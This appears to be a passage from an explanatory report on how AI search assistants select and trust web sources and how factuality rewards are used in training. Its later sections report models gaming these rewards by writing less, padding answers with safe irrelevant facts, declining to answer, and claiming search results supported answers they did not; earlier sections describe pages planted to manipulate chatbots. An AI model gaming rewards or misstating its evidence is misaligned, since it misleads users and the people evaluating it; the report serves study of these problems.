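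Jin and colleagues argue that source quality strongly affects answer quality because, among nine systems, those with more factual sources tended to answer more questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. GPT-5 had the best sources and the most correct answers, but it may simply be a better model. GPT-4o had the fourth-best sources and the fewest correct answers. The source scores are also averages over all 100 queries, rather than scores for the questions the systems were answering.

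All the chat models in these audits date from 2025 or earlier. The errors that occurred, or could have occurred, in these audits are likely to affect audits of newer models too, but the rankings may not apply to those models.

### Failures of search, source choice and reading

When an answer cites a poor page, the search may have returned nothing better, or the model may have passed over a good page. These failures need different remedies, but most audits cannot distinguish them because they examine only the cited pages. Jin and colleagues, for instance, excluded pages that a model had visited but not cited.

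An experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2, a model that relies on an outside search tool, came closer to separating the effect of the search tool from that of the model. With reasoning off, the model's sources scored 70.1 with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee, so better search helped even though the model stayed the same. Turning reasoning on raised the Tavily score to 75.8, almost as large a gain as switching to Gensee, but slightly lowered the Gensee score, to 74.1.

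One query in this experiment shows how reasoning can make up for a poor search. A user wanted a laptop that met several requirements, and Tavily returned pages that covered only one. The model accepted those pages when it ran without reasoning, but with reasoning it identified what was missing and searched again.

Aral and colleagues describe a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University of how accurately ChatGPT Search identified the sources of news quotations. ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. In a 2025 follow-up, AI search engines cited incorrect news sources 60% of the time, and Grok did so 94% of the time. It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether the search never found the original article or the model had it and named another. These tests used early products, so the percentages are probably out of date.

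Reading errors are easier to identify because one can compare the answer with the page. Aral and colleagues describe an AI Overview that said women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study it referred to had found the higher risk in women who decided against an abortion. Google had found a relevant source but reversed its result, so a better search or a stricter choice of sources would not have prevented the mistake.

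Of the labels Xu and colleagues used, "Incorrect" is the closest to a reading error, and it applied to 2.7% of claims. "Omitted" is harder to interpret, because the model may have added something it learned in training, invented a detail or used a video that the verifier did not open. An "Ambiguous" claim need not involve a mistake by the model. For example, if one page dates a film to 2023 and another to 2024, the model can read both correctly and still have to choose one date.

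Some questions have no good source. In another example from Aral and colleagues, someone asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. Perplexity and the Arc search engine confidently described the theory and supplied bogus references. The correct answer was that no such theory seemed to exist.

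## When search results disagree, repeat one another or are planted

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues that 57% of web queries return pages that contradict each other. A model could report any of these pages faithfully, so it needs something other than faithfulness to a source to choose an answer.

Some contradictions disappear on closer reading. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to the same question. One page placed coral snakes in Africa and another in the southern United States, because different species live in each. Pages about the Florida panther disagreed on whether it was close to extinction, probably because one was written before numbers recovered. Two pages on whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics dealt with different sweeteners. A model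 can resolve such cases by noticing the difference or asking the user what they meant, but careful reading does not resolve every conflict.

### Four ways to handle a conflict

A model can follow the majority of pages, follow the most reliable one, report the disagreement or decline to answer. The best choice depends on the question, as three cases illustrate. In the first, the council's archive gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened, but the travel blog and its copy give 1913. The second is whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, which scientists have not settled. In the third, a hypothetical news event, a ship has hit the bridge. Dozens of sites repeat an early report of two deaths, but the police have just announced that nobody died.

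| Approach | Opening year | Aspartame | Ship accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 1913, which is wrong | Whichever view fills more pages | Two deaths, which is wrong |
| Follow the most reliable source | 1931 | One body's view, as if it were settled | No deaths, if the search found the police statement |
| Report the disagreement | Both years, though one has better evidence | Both views and the evidence for them | Both figures, with the time of each |
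| Decline to answer | No answer to an easy question | No answer, though much is known | No answer, which was sensible before the police spoke |

Following the majority works when many people have looked into a question independently, but not when they have copied each other. In a developing story, the first report has had the most time to spread.

Following the most reliable source works for the bridge, if the model knows which one that is, but for aspartame it hides a real dispute. One page that Wan and colleagues retrieved described an observational study in which people who consumed large quantities of artificial sweeteners had a 13% higher risk of cancer. Another, a Reuters article from June 2023, reported that the International Agency for Research on Cancer was about to list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The article also said that a French study of 100,000 adults could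 not prove that aspartame caused the extra cancers, and that regulators around the world allow aspartame. The two pages were on opposite sides in the dataset, but they probably refer to the same study.

A useful answer would therefore include the association between aspartame and cancer, the lack of proof that aspartame causes it, and the positions of the agency and the regulators. "Experts disagree" would be true but much less informative. The answer should also identify the agency's critics, because the criticism in the Reuters article came from trade associations for sweeteners and soft drinks.

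A chatbot that declines to answer avoids repeating a falsehood but may also withhold a correct answer. NewsGuard, the company that rates news sites, also tests chatbots on false claims in the news. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, the share of questions that chatbots declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, as they adopted web search. The share of answers repeating false information rose by about 17 percentage points, to 35%. The other 14 points or so of the fall in declined questions must have gone to answers that did not repeat the falsehood.

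Whether to answer also depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good. Answering is then worthwhile if

P(answer is right) / P(answer is wrong) > c

Odds of 3 to 1 are good enough for a quiz question, where c might be 1, but not for the dose of a medicine, where c might be 100.

*Don't Pick a Winner* covers a related conflict, between a retrieved page and what the model learned in training, and argues against choosing a fixed rule in advance to resolve it. In May 2024, for example, Google's AI search was repeating jokes from web pages when it suggested adding glue to pizza sauce and eating a rock a day. Whether it works better to always follow the page or always rely on training depends on how often pages are right. The proposed method takes an estimate of how often the retrieved text is right and weighs the two sources accordingly.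 On one dataset, it beat every fixed method when that estimate was correct. Developers of a real search product would have to find the estimate themselves, and it would vary by topic, for example between questions about bridges and questions about wars.

A benchmark may also have no way to record an unresolved conflict. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), which tests models on long web searches, the verifier must choose one of three ordinary verdicts even when the cited sources disagree. The verifier does not favor official or primary sources unless the task asks for them.

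### Why a copy adds no evidence

Some invented numbers for the bridge example show how much difference it makes to notice that one page is a copy. Suppose 1931 and 1913 are the only possible years and are equally likely before the search. The archive's record favours 1931 by 9 to 1, and the blog favours 1913 by 3 to 1. These are likelihood ratios, so they multiply:

odds on 1931 = 9 × 1/3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 75%. If the model counts the copy as a further 3 to 1 for 1913, the odds become 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, a tie. More copies make the error worse.

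| Pages giving 1913 | Probability of 1931, counting copies as new evidence | Probability of 1931, recognising copies |
|---|---|---|
| The blog | 75% | 75% |
| The blog and one copy | 50% | 75% |
| The blog and two copies | 25% | 75% |
| The blog and three copies | 10% | 75% |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that they did not take the claim from one another or from a common origin. The owner of the third page would have copied 1913 from the blog whether 1913 was right or wrong, so the copy has a ratio of 1 and leaves the product unchanged.

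Sources can also be partly independent. Suppose the third page's owner had checked the year, and the check would have caught half of all wrong years and never rejected a right one. Finding 1913 on that page would then favour 1913 by 2 to 1, and the odds on 1931 would be 9 / (3 × 2), or 1.5, a probability of 60%. Similarly, a newspaper that checks an agency report before printing it adds some evidence, but less than one that sent its own reporter.

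Models sometimes trace claims to their origin. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a question about how many people had signed an online petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign. ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. If so, the pages repeating the figure were only about as reliable as those accounts, no matter how many pages there were.

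### What models follow in experiments

In an early experiment on conflicting web pages, Wan and colleagues gave language models a yes-or-no question with two paragraphs from the web, one supporting each answer, and recorded which answer the models chose. The models, including GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2, date from 2023. All except GPT-4 sided more often with paragraphs whose content closely matched the question. Editing a paragraph to seem more relevant made the models choose its answer much more often, while adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or made them choose it less often.

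The researchers concluded that models rely too much on relevance and ignore signs of quality that people consider important. But they had removed web addresses and publication dates and told the models to use only the text, so the models could not consider the publisher. A language model had also added the references, so ignoring them was less of a mistake than it appears.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) directly tested the effect of the publisher on 13 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used fictional people, buildings and events so that the models could not rely on anything learned in training. They gave each model two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

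All the models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Overall, they favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. This order is a reasonable starting point for dates and official records, but less so for figures that a government has reason to distort.

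Repetition could reverse the order. In the next test, a government agency gave one answer and social media users gave another. The researchers varied how the users' answer appeared.

| How the social media answer appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 percentage points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 percentage points |
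| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 percentage points |

Printing one user's table twice made the models prefer that user to the government, even though the repetition added no evidence. Naming a second user might add some evidence, but the models still sided with the government when the table appeared only once. They responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources. In the bridge example, a model like this could give the wrong answer even if the third page credited the blog.

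Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, to give similar answers with and without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training removed up to 79% of the effect of repetition and kept at least 72% of the original preference between sources. It is unclear whether the method would work on ordinary web pages, which rarely repeat each other word for word.

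In the experiment, the models could also choose "Can't be answered", which was the right choice when two equally plausible tables disagreed and neither had a source. Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and only one gave it more than 50%.

These were multiple-choice questions about short tables, and the models answered without reasoning first. Current assistants may do better, especially when they can search again. But asking a model which sources it considers credible is not a reliable way to predict which ones it will favor. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when answering.

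Judging reliability and acting on it may be separate problems. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that the language models it tested did not properly adjust their confidence when evidence was unreliable. In *ConflictScore* (2026), researchers asked a model to assess how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

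### Planting a page where there are few others

People published misleading pages to influence search engines long before chatbots existed. AI answers give them another reason to do so, because a model may repeat a page's claim in its own words to someone who never sees the page. For this to work, the search must return the page and the model must accept its claim. Both are more likely when few good pages compete with it, a situation researchers call a data void.

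The BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain planted a harmless false claim in an article on his personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put him first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the subject was easy to dominate because almost nobody had been searching for it. Nobody had written a page contradicting him either, because the contest never took place.

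Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival claim to the title, but the chatbot she tried still named Germain. He suspects that his claim had an advantage because several other pages had repeated it, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, a reliable article exposing the hoax helped keep it in the chatbot's answers, though a model that interpreted the article correctly would have named neither journalist.

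Scam shops exploit the same weakness for money. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy 151 brands. Risky sites, including imitations of real shops and sellers of counterfeit goods, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

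Fake sites came up more often for smaller brands and for questions about a brand's regional websites. This is probably because few genuine pages exist about a small brand, and a brand with no shop in a particular country has no genuine page there. The only site that matches the question may then be a fake. Podqi chose the questions, so these rates do not show how often shoppers in general see such sites.

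### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites unconnected to the newspaper Pravda, republishes pro-Russian propaganda in large quantities. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls this "LLM grooming" and describes its "potential intent" as getting chatbots to reproduce the propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard concluded more firmly that the network aims to influence chatbots instead of persuading people directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

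*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputes this. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, choosing obscure ones, and grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

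Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 14 responded to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to questions that closely matched detailed stories on Pravda sites. None responded to the questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers attribute the citations to a lack of better pages, not to successful manipulation.

The distinction between data voids and deliberate planting is less sharp than this suggests. A data void explains why a chatbot would cite a Pravda page, but someone still had to put the page there, and a publisher who wanted to influence chatbots would do best on these neglected subjects. The researchers accept that people may create data voids artificially. Their results are good evidence that the effect on ordinary users was small in April 2025, but weaker evidence about what the Pravda network intended or what it might achieve when a new subject suddenly becomes important.

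Of the same 34 answers, 30 cited Pravda sites without supporting the false claim, but about a third of those 30 presented the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. When an answer reports the disagreement without that warning, a reader could easily take the false claim and its refutation as equally credible.

In a later test, in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search, which counted as failing to challenge a story when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood, failed more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, although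 Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they were asked about. NewsGuard had already investigated every story, so the test is little evidence of how these tools handle stories that fact-checkers have missed.

When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI did mention that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. A model that followed the most reliable source would also fail here, unless it checked that the magazine had published the story.

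### Partisan sites that look like local news

Some political groups in the United States publish websites that look like local newspapers. Critics call these sites "pink slime". Malay Mail's *Phoney ‘news’ portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) reports that NewsGuard counted at least 1,265 of them, compared with 1,213 websites of real local newspapers. As newspapers close, there are fewer other pages with answers to questions about local politics.

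In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots in Politico. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports the results for 168 answers to election questions connected with six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Partisan sites appeared in 48.2% of the answers, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The share of answers with partisan sites ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers.

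Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard says the left-leaning networks published much more often in that period, so the gap may not come from a political preference in the models. The questions centred on these sites, so the audit does not show how often they appear in election answers generally. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

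NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) examined a newer network of 37 sites shortly before the November elections. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in his district cared about affordability, the chatbot put McCann first for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and cited the Beacon.

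The articles link to voting records and real news reports, so many of their claims may be true. The answer can still mislead, because a site that covers only one candidate will contain more detail about his plans than about his opponent's. A verifier that compared each claim with the cited page would not detect this imbalance.

The sites are also a real example of sources that are not independent. The security firm VisionHeight found that all 37 dated from 15 September and that all but one were registered within eight minutes. The same candidates appear on different sites, some resembling local news and others offering openly partisan opinion or state-wide coverage. A model that counts pages can count this as agreement between several publishers. NPR could not find out who runs the sites, and the Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement.

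ChatGPT cited the network in its answers to 19 of NPR's 37 test questions. When NPR asked about five city council candidates, a subject with even less news coverage, ChatGPT cited one of the sites every time. Gemini never cited the network, but it declined to answer seven of the 37 questions. Google's ordinary first-page results and its AI Overviews did not include the sites either, which suggests Google's search had kept them out before any model could read them.

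Gemini did much worse in NewsGuard's audit, where 41.7% of its answers cited a partisan site. NewsGuard tested different sites, some of them probably older and better established in Google's index, so Gemini's clean result in NPR's test does not mean that it can recognise such sites in general. NPR also asked each question only once, and chatbots can cite different pages when asked the same question again.

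### Machine-written pages

Language models make it easy to produce planted pages in large numbers. Hundreds of articles appeared on the 37 sites in batches, so VisionHeight suspected that the operator had used AI to write them. In its article on foreign propaganda, NPR reports that output has grown on at least one pro-Kremlin site as propagandists use AI. Neither account shows how much of an ordinary page of search results is machine-written, or whether search engines rank such pages above others.

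There is some evidence that language models tend to favour machine-written text when retrieved passages conflict. Tan and colleagues reported this in 2024, in work cited by Schuster and colleagues. A machine-written page could therefore have an advantage even if the search engine did not favour it, though newer models may behave differently.

A machine-written page can be correct. If a language model summarised the council's archive correctly, its page would give 1931 and deserve almost as much trust as the archive on that point, but it would not be a second, independent source. Machine-written copies are harder to recognise because a language model can reword the same claim on every page. A program that removes duplicates would probably catch the third page in the bridge example, whose owner copied the blog's text, but it might count a reworded version as new evidence for 1913.

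## Scoring answers against search results during training

Developers also use search results during training to decide which answers a model should learn from. OpenAI used human judges for this in 2021. Researchers have since automated the judging with programs that run the searches and compare the results with the answer.

### How OpenAI trained WebGPT

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary, including the question, part of the current page and its past actions. This summary was its only record of earlier steps. The model then produced one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After at most 100 actions, it wrote its answer from the question and the passages it had quoted.

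GPT-3 could not use these commands without further training, so Nakano and colleagues paid contractors to answer about 6,000 questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. More than 90% of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers removed links to Reddit and Quora so that the model could not copy answers from those sites.

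Imitation alone was unlikely to produce answers much better than the contractors' own. The contractors therefore also made about 21,500 comparisons between two of the model's answers to the same question. The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense.
2. Read the first answer and its quotations.
3. Rate how trustworthy the quoted sources are.
4. Mark how well the sources support each claim, and how relevant the claim is.
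5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, useful information and coherence.
7. Decide which answer is more useful overall, or call a tie.

Training used only the last decision, and treated "much better" and "better" as the same. For most of the project, the earlier ratings were optional in nine out of ten comparisons. The researchers tried teaching the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not make it significantly more accurate. A low rating for a source therefore affected WebGPT only if it also changed which answer the contractor preferred. The instructions encouraged contractors to consider sources when choosing, since they listed unsupported information first among the things to consider and counted a claim as supported only if it was common knowledge or had a reliable reference.

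The reward model learned from about 16,000 of the comparisons. The researchers used it to train WebGPT by reinforcement learning and, separately, to choose the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers that WebGPT wrote to a question. Choosing among answers worked better. People preferred the best of 64 answers to those of a version trained only by imitation 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little, so the best version of WebGPT used no reinforcement learning.

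People preferred this version's answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the citations, hired new contractors, and told them to check doubtful claims with a search engine. On TruthfulQA, WebGPT sometimes quoted unreliable sources. Nakano and colleagues suggest the cause was the change from Reddit questions to ones designed to invite false answers.

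### Why the contractors judged support

OpenAI asked the contractors who compared answers for training to judge whether the quotations supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. Support is easier to judge and easier to write clear instructions for, so contractors agree more often and each comparison is more useful for training the reward model. Even so, two contractors agreed on only 73% of comparisons. One disadvantage, discussed in the next section, is that the model chooses which quotations the contractor sees.

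DeepMind trained GopherCite in a similar way, with human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning. When GopherCite answered questions, the reward model also scored several possible answers, and the system could decline to answer if even the best one had a low score.

### From contractors to automatic verifiers

Each comparison for WebGPT took about 10 minutes on average, so 21,500 of them would have taken about 3,600 hours. A 2023 estimate puts the cost of having people verify one long answer at $4.

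Two automatic methods from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore (described earlier), use language models for most of the steps in scoring answers against search results. Like VeriScore, SAFE runs a Google search for each atomic claim, but it tries to verify every claim instead of only the checkable ones. Researchers developed both methods to evaluate models, but their scores can also serve as rewards.

Scoring answers against search results is difficult to do during training because it is slow. A modest training run with 4,000 questions and four answers to each would need 16,000 scores. Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriScore takes 100 seconds per answer, so calculating the scores one after another would take more than 18 days. The faster VeriFastScore would reduce this to about three days.

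In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) kept VeriScore's separate steps but ran many of them at the same time. They report that scoring an answer then took less than five seconds. At that speed, scoring 16,000 answers takes less than a day, but claim extraction and verification alone used 32 high-end graphics processors.

### A reward for supported claims

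Their reward, in a paper that first appeared in 2025, has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the search results support. The first part of the score is roughly the share of claims that are supported. The second part rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. The third part is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. In it, B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from an earlier reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third parts count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

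The researchers added 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also favours longer answers. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5 on the first part, while an answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.9.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model first learned to imitate the best-supported of its own answers to about 3,000 questions. In reinforcement learning, it then wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 further questions, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the four more probable. The model answered from memory, without a search tool, and only the verifier saw the search results.

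On average across six sets of questions, the share of claims with support rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's 54.4% of the time. The model was trained without the reward for detail (λ = 0).

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used VeriScore to measure the improvement, so the model may have learned to score well on VeriScore instead of becoming more accurate. They reduced this risk by using different language models for extraction and verification in the final test. They did not have people check the results, because of the cost.

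### A reward for avoiding contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a simpler reward, which they call binary:

reward = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise

The paper's abstract describes this as rewarding an answer only if it is entirely correct. The formula is more lenient, because a claim that no passage addresses does not count as a contradiction.

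To save time, the researchers searched Google before training began. For each question, they used an existing reference answer as the search query and saved up to ten pages, dropping questions that had fewer than three pages. During training, a program picked the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and a language model compared them with the trained model's whole answer at once. This was two to four times as fast as using VeriScore. But if the trained model mentions something that the reference answer does not, the saved pages are less likely to cover it, so an error about it is more likely to go undetected.

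The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, with this reward and with a VeriScore reward. This model too answered from memory. The table's last column gives its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the general quality of answers.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
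| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The two rewards reduced unsupported claims by similar amounts. They differed more on short questions and on general quality, but the quality comparison may understate how well the VeriScore reward can do, because it seems to have lacked the relevance part that Meta's researchers had added to prevent a decline in quality. The paper also describes a rule to stop training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. The VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the rule either did not apply to it or took effect too late.

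Much of the improvement on short questions came from declining to answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the model declined 55% of the questions. Its share of wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, and its share of correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers did not allow it to decline, it was as accurate as before, so it had not forgotten the answers.

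The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly learned to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong.

### One answer under both rewards

To see how the rewards differ, suppose the model writes this about the bridge: "The bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry. It carries 9,000 vehicles a day. Its designer also built the town hall." All four claims are true. The search finds support for the first three but nothing about the designer.

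The table shows scores for this answer and some variations. The scores leave out the detail part of Meta's reward, as in the main experiment, and the relevance part, which would add 0.1 for any answer the judge preferred.

| Answer | Supported claims | Meta's reward, F / (T + 1) | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four true claims | 3 of 4 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Without the claim about the designer | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
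| With a false claim about the designer instead, on which the search also finds nothing | 3 of 4 | 0.60 | 1 |
| The four true claims and a wrong length, which a page contradicts | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know." | 0 of 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under Meta's reward, a model scores higher if it deletes a true claim that the search found nothing about. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the chance that the search supports it is higher than the current value of F / (T + 1). With three supported claims out of three (F = T = 3), a fourth needs a better than 75% chance of support. A model that learns this will tend to leave out facts that few web pages mention, even when it could state them correctly.

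The binary reward lets the model keep the true claim about the designer, but it would also let the model keep a false one. Neither reward can distinguish between the two, because nothing in the search results shows which is true.

The binary reward is also no higher for an answer that includes more information, and each added claim risks losing it, so the safest answer is "I don't know". If each claim had an independent 5% chance of contradicting a passage, an answer with 10 claims would earn the reward 60% of the time and one with 20 claims 36% of the time.

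Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) handle missing evidence in a third way in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They do all their checking before reinforcement learning starts. The original model answers each question eight times, and the researchers compare its claims with a copy of Wikipedia, labelling each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They turn the supported claims into a checklist for the question, and use both the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up. They use claims that lack enough information for neither purpose.

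During reinforcement learning, one part of the reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers correctly:

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

The three terms count the checklist items that the answer agrees with, contradicts or leaves out. An answer of "I don't know" gets 0 here, unlike under the binary reward. Another part of the reward is the small model's average estimate for the answer's claims. The claim about the designer would therefore get an estimate based on what the small model had learned from other claims, rather than passing or failing automatically.

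### How models exploit these rewards

A common way for a model to exploit such a reward is to write less, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. Another is to choose safe facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in early experiments at Meta replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Almost every claim had support, but the answer was of little use to someone asking about Wildes.

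Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured this by training the same model with different parts of their reward.

| Parts of the reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | How often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
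| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version trained for support and detail had the highest share of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred its answers least often. Its answers were full of general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding relevance to the score corrected this but lowered the share of supported claims by a few percentage points. When the researchers gave more weight to detail, the problem returned.

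Answers did not become shorter in this experiment, although this was expected. Even the model trained only for support gave more supported claims than the original model, perhaps partly because the 1 in the formula penalises very short answers.

The binary reward has no such protection, so Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on a penalty for changing the model too much, a common part of reinforcement learning. The training program maximises

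reward − β × D

where D measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. If the original would have answered a question in four paragraphs, replying in one sentence increases D. With β at 0.001, the model still learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The right value probably depends on the model, because the researchers used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B in their main results without losing quality.

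Chen, Asai and colleagues also found that a simple contradiction check was not enough by itself. When they rewarded the share of claims that no passage contradicted, the model added correct statements that were less relevant. When the verifier gave a factuality rating from 0 to 10 instead of a pass or fail, the model learned to write in the style the verifier rated higher. They conclude that the pass-or-fail reward works because it applies to the whole answer and gives no partial credit. A correct but irrelevant sentence can't make up for an error elsewhere, so the model has less to gain from adding it.

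### Correct answers with invented evidence

Developers can avoid some of these problems by training on questions with known short answers. The reward is then 1 if the model's answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't, and no verifier has to read any web pages. Search-R1, a method from 2025, trains models to use a search tool this way.

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a reward can miss. A model trained with Search-R1 was asked where France and the United States signed the Louisiana Purchase in 1803. Its search returned three documents covering the price, the date of signing, the Senate's approval and the ceremonies that followed, but none mentioned Paris. The model still answered Paris and wrote that it knew this from the search results.

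Paris is correct, so this answer would earn the full reward for correctness. A model that remembered the place and invented the evidence would earn the same reward as one that found the place in a document. Rewarding answers with invented evidence may teach a model to stop searching too early, which is harmful when its memory is wrong. In another example, a model's search did not find a film's release year, so the model guessed the year and named the wrong film as the earlier of two.

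Huang, Tang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge how often the models' reasoning depended on facts that were not in the information provided.

| Training method | Invented evidence among correct answers | Among wrong answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.6% | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| SOAR without its source reward | 2.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| SOAR | 1.3% | 6.9% | 4.1% |

People agreed with 197 of 200 of the judge's decisions. In SOAR, the model writes down what it remembers about each search query and sees these notes beside the search results. Before answering, it has to declare whether it relied on its memory or on the search. The reward is

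1 for a correct answer + 0.2 for the right format + 0.1 if the declared source contains the answer

before a final adjustment of the scale. A correct answer that names the wrong source still earns 1.2 out of 1.3, so the last part is only a mild incentive.

The comparison with Search-R1 probably exaggerates SOAR's improvement. SOAR puts the model's notes from memory in the same block as the search results, and the judge was told to check whether the reasoning depended on that block. If the judge saw the whole block, "Paris" would have counted as invented for Search-R1 but as grounded for SOAR whenever the model had written it in its notes. This could explain much of the fall from 16.1% to 6.8%, which came from the new layout alone. The further fall to 4.1% is better evidence for the source reward, because the layout stayed the same.

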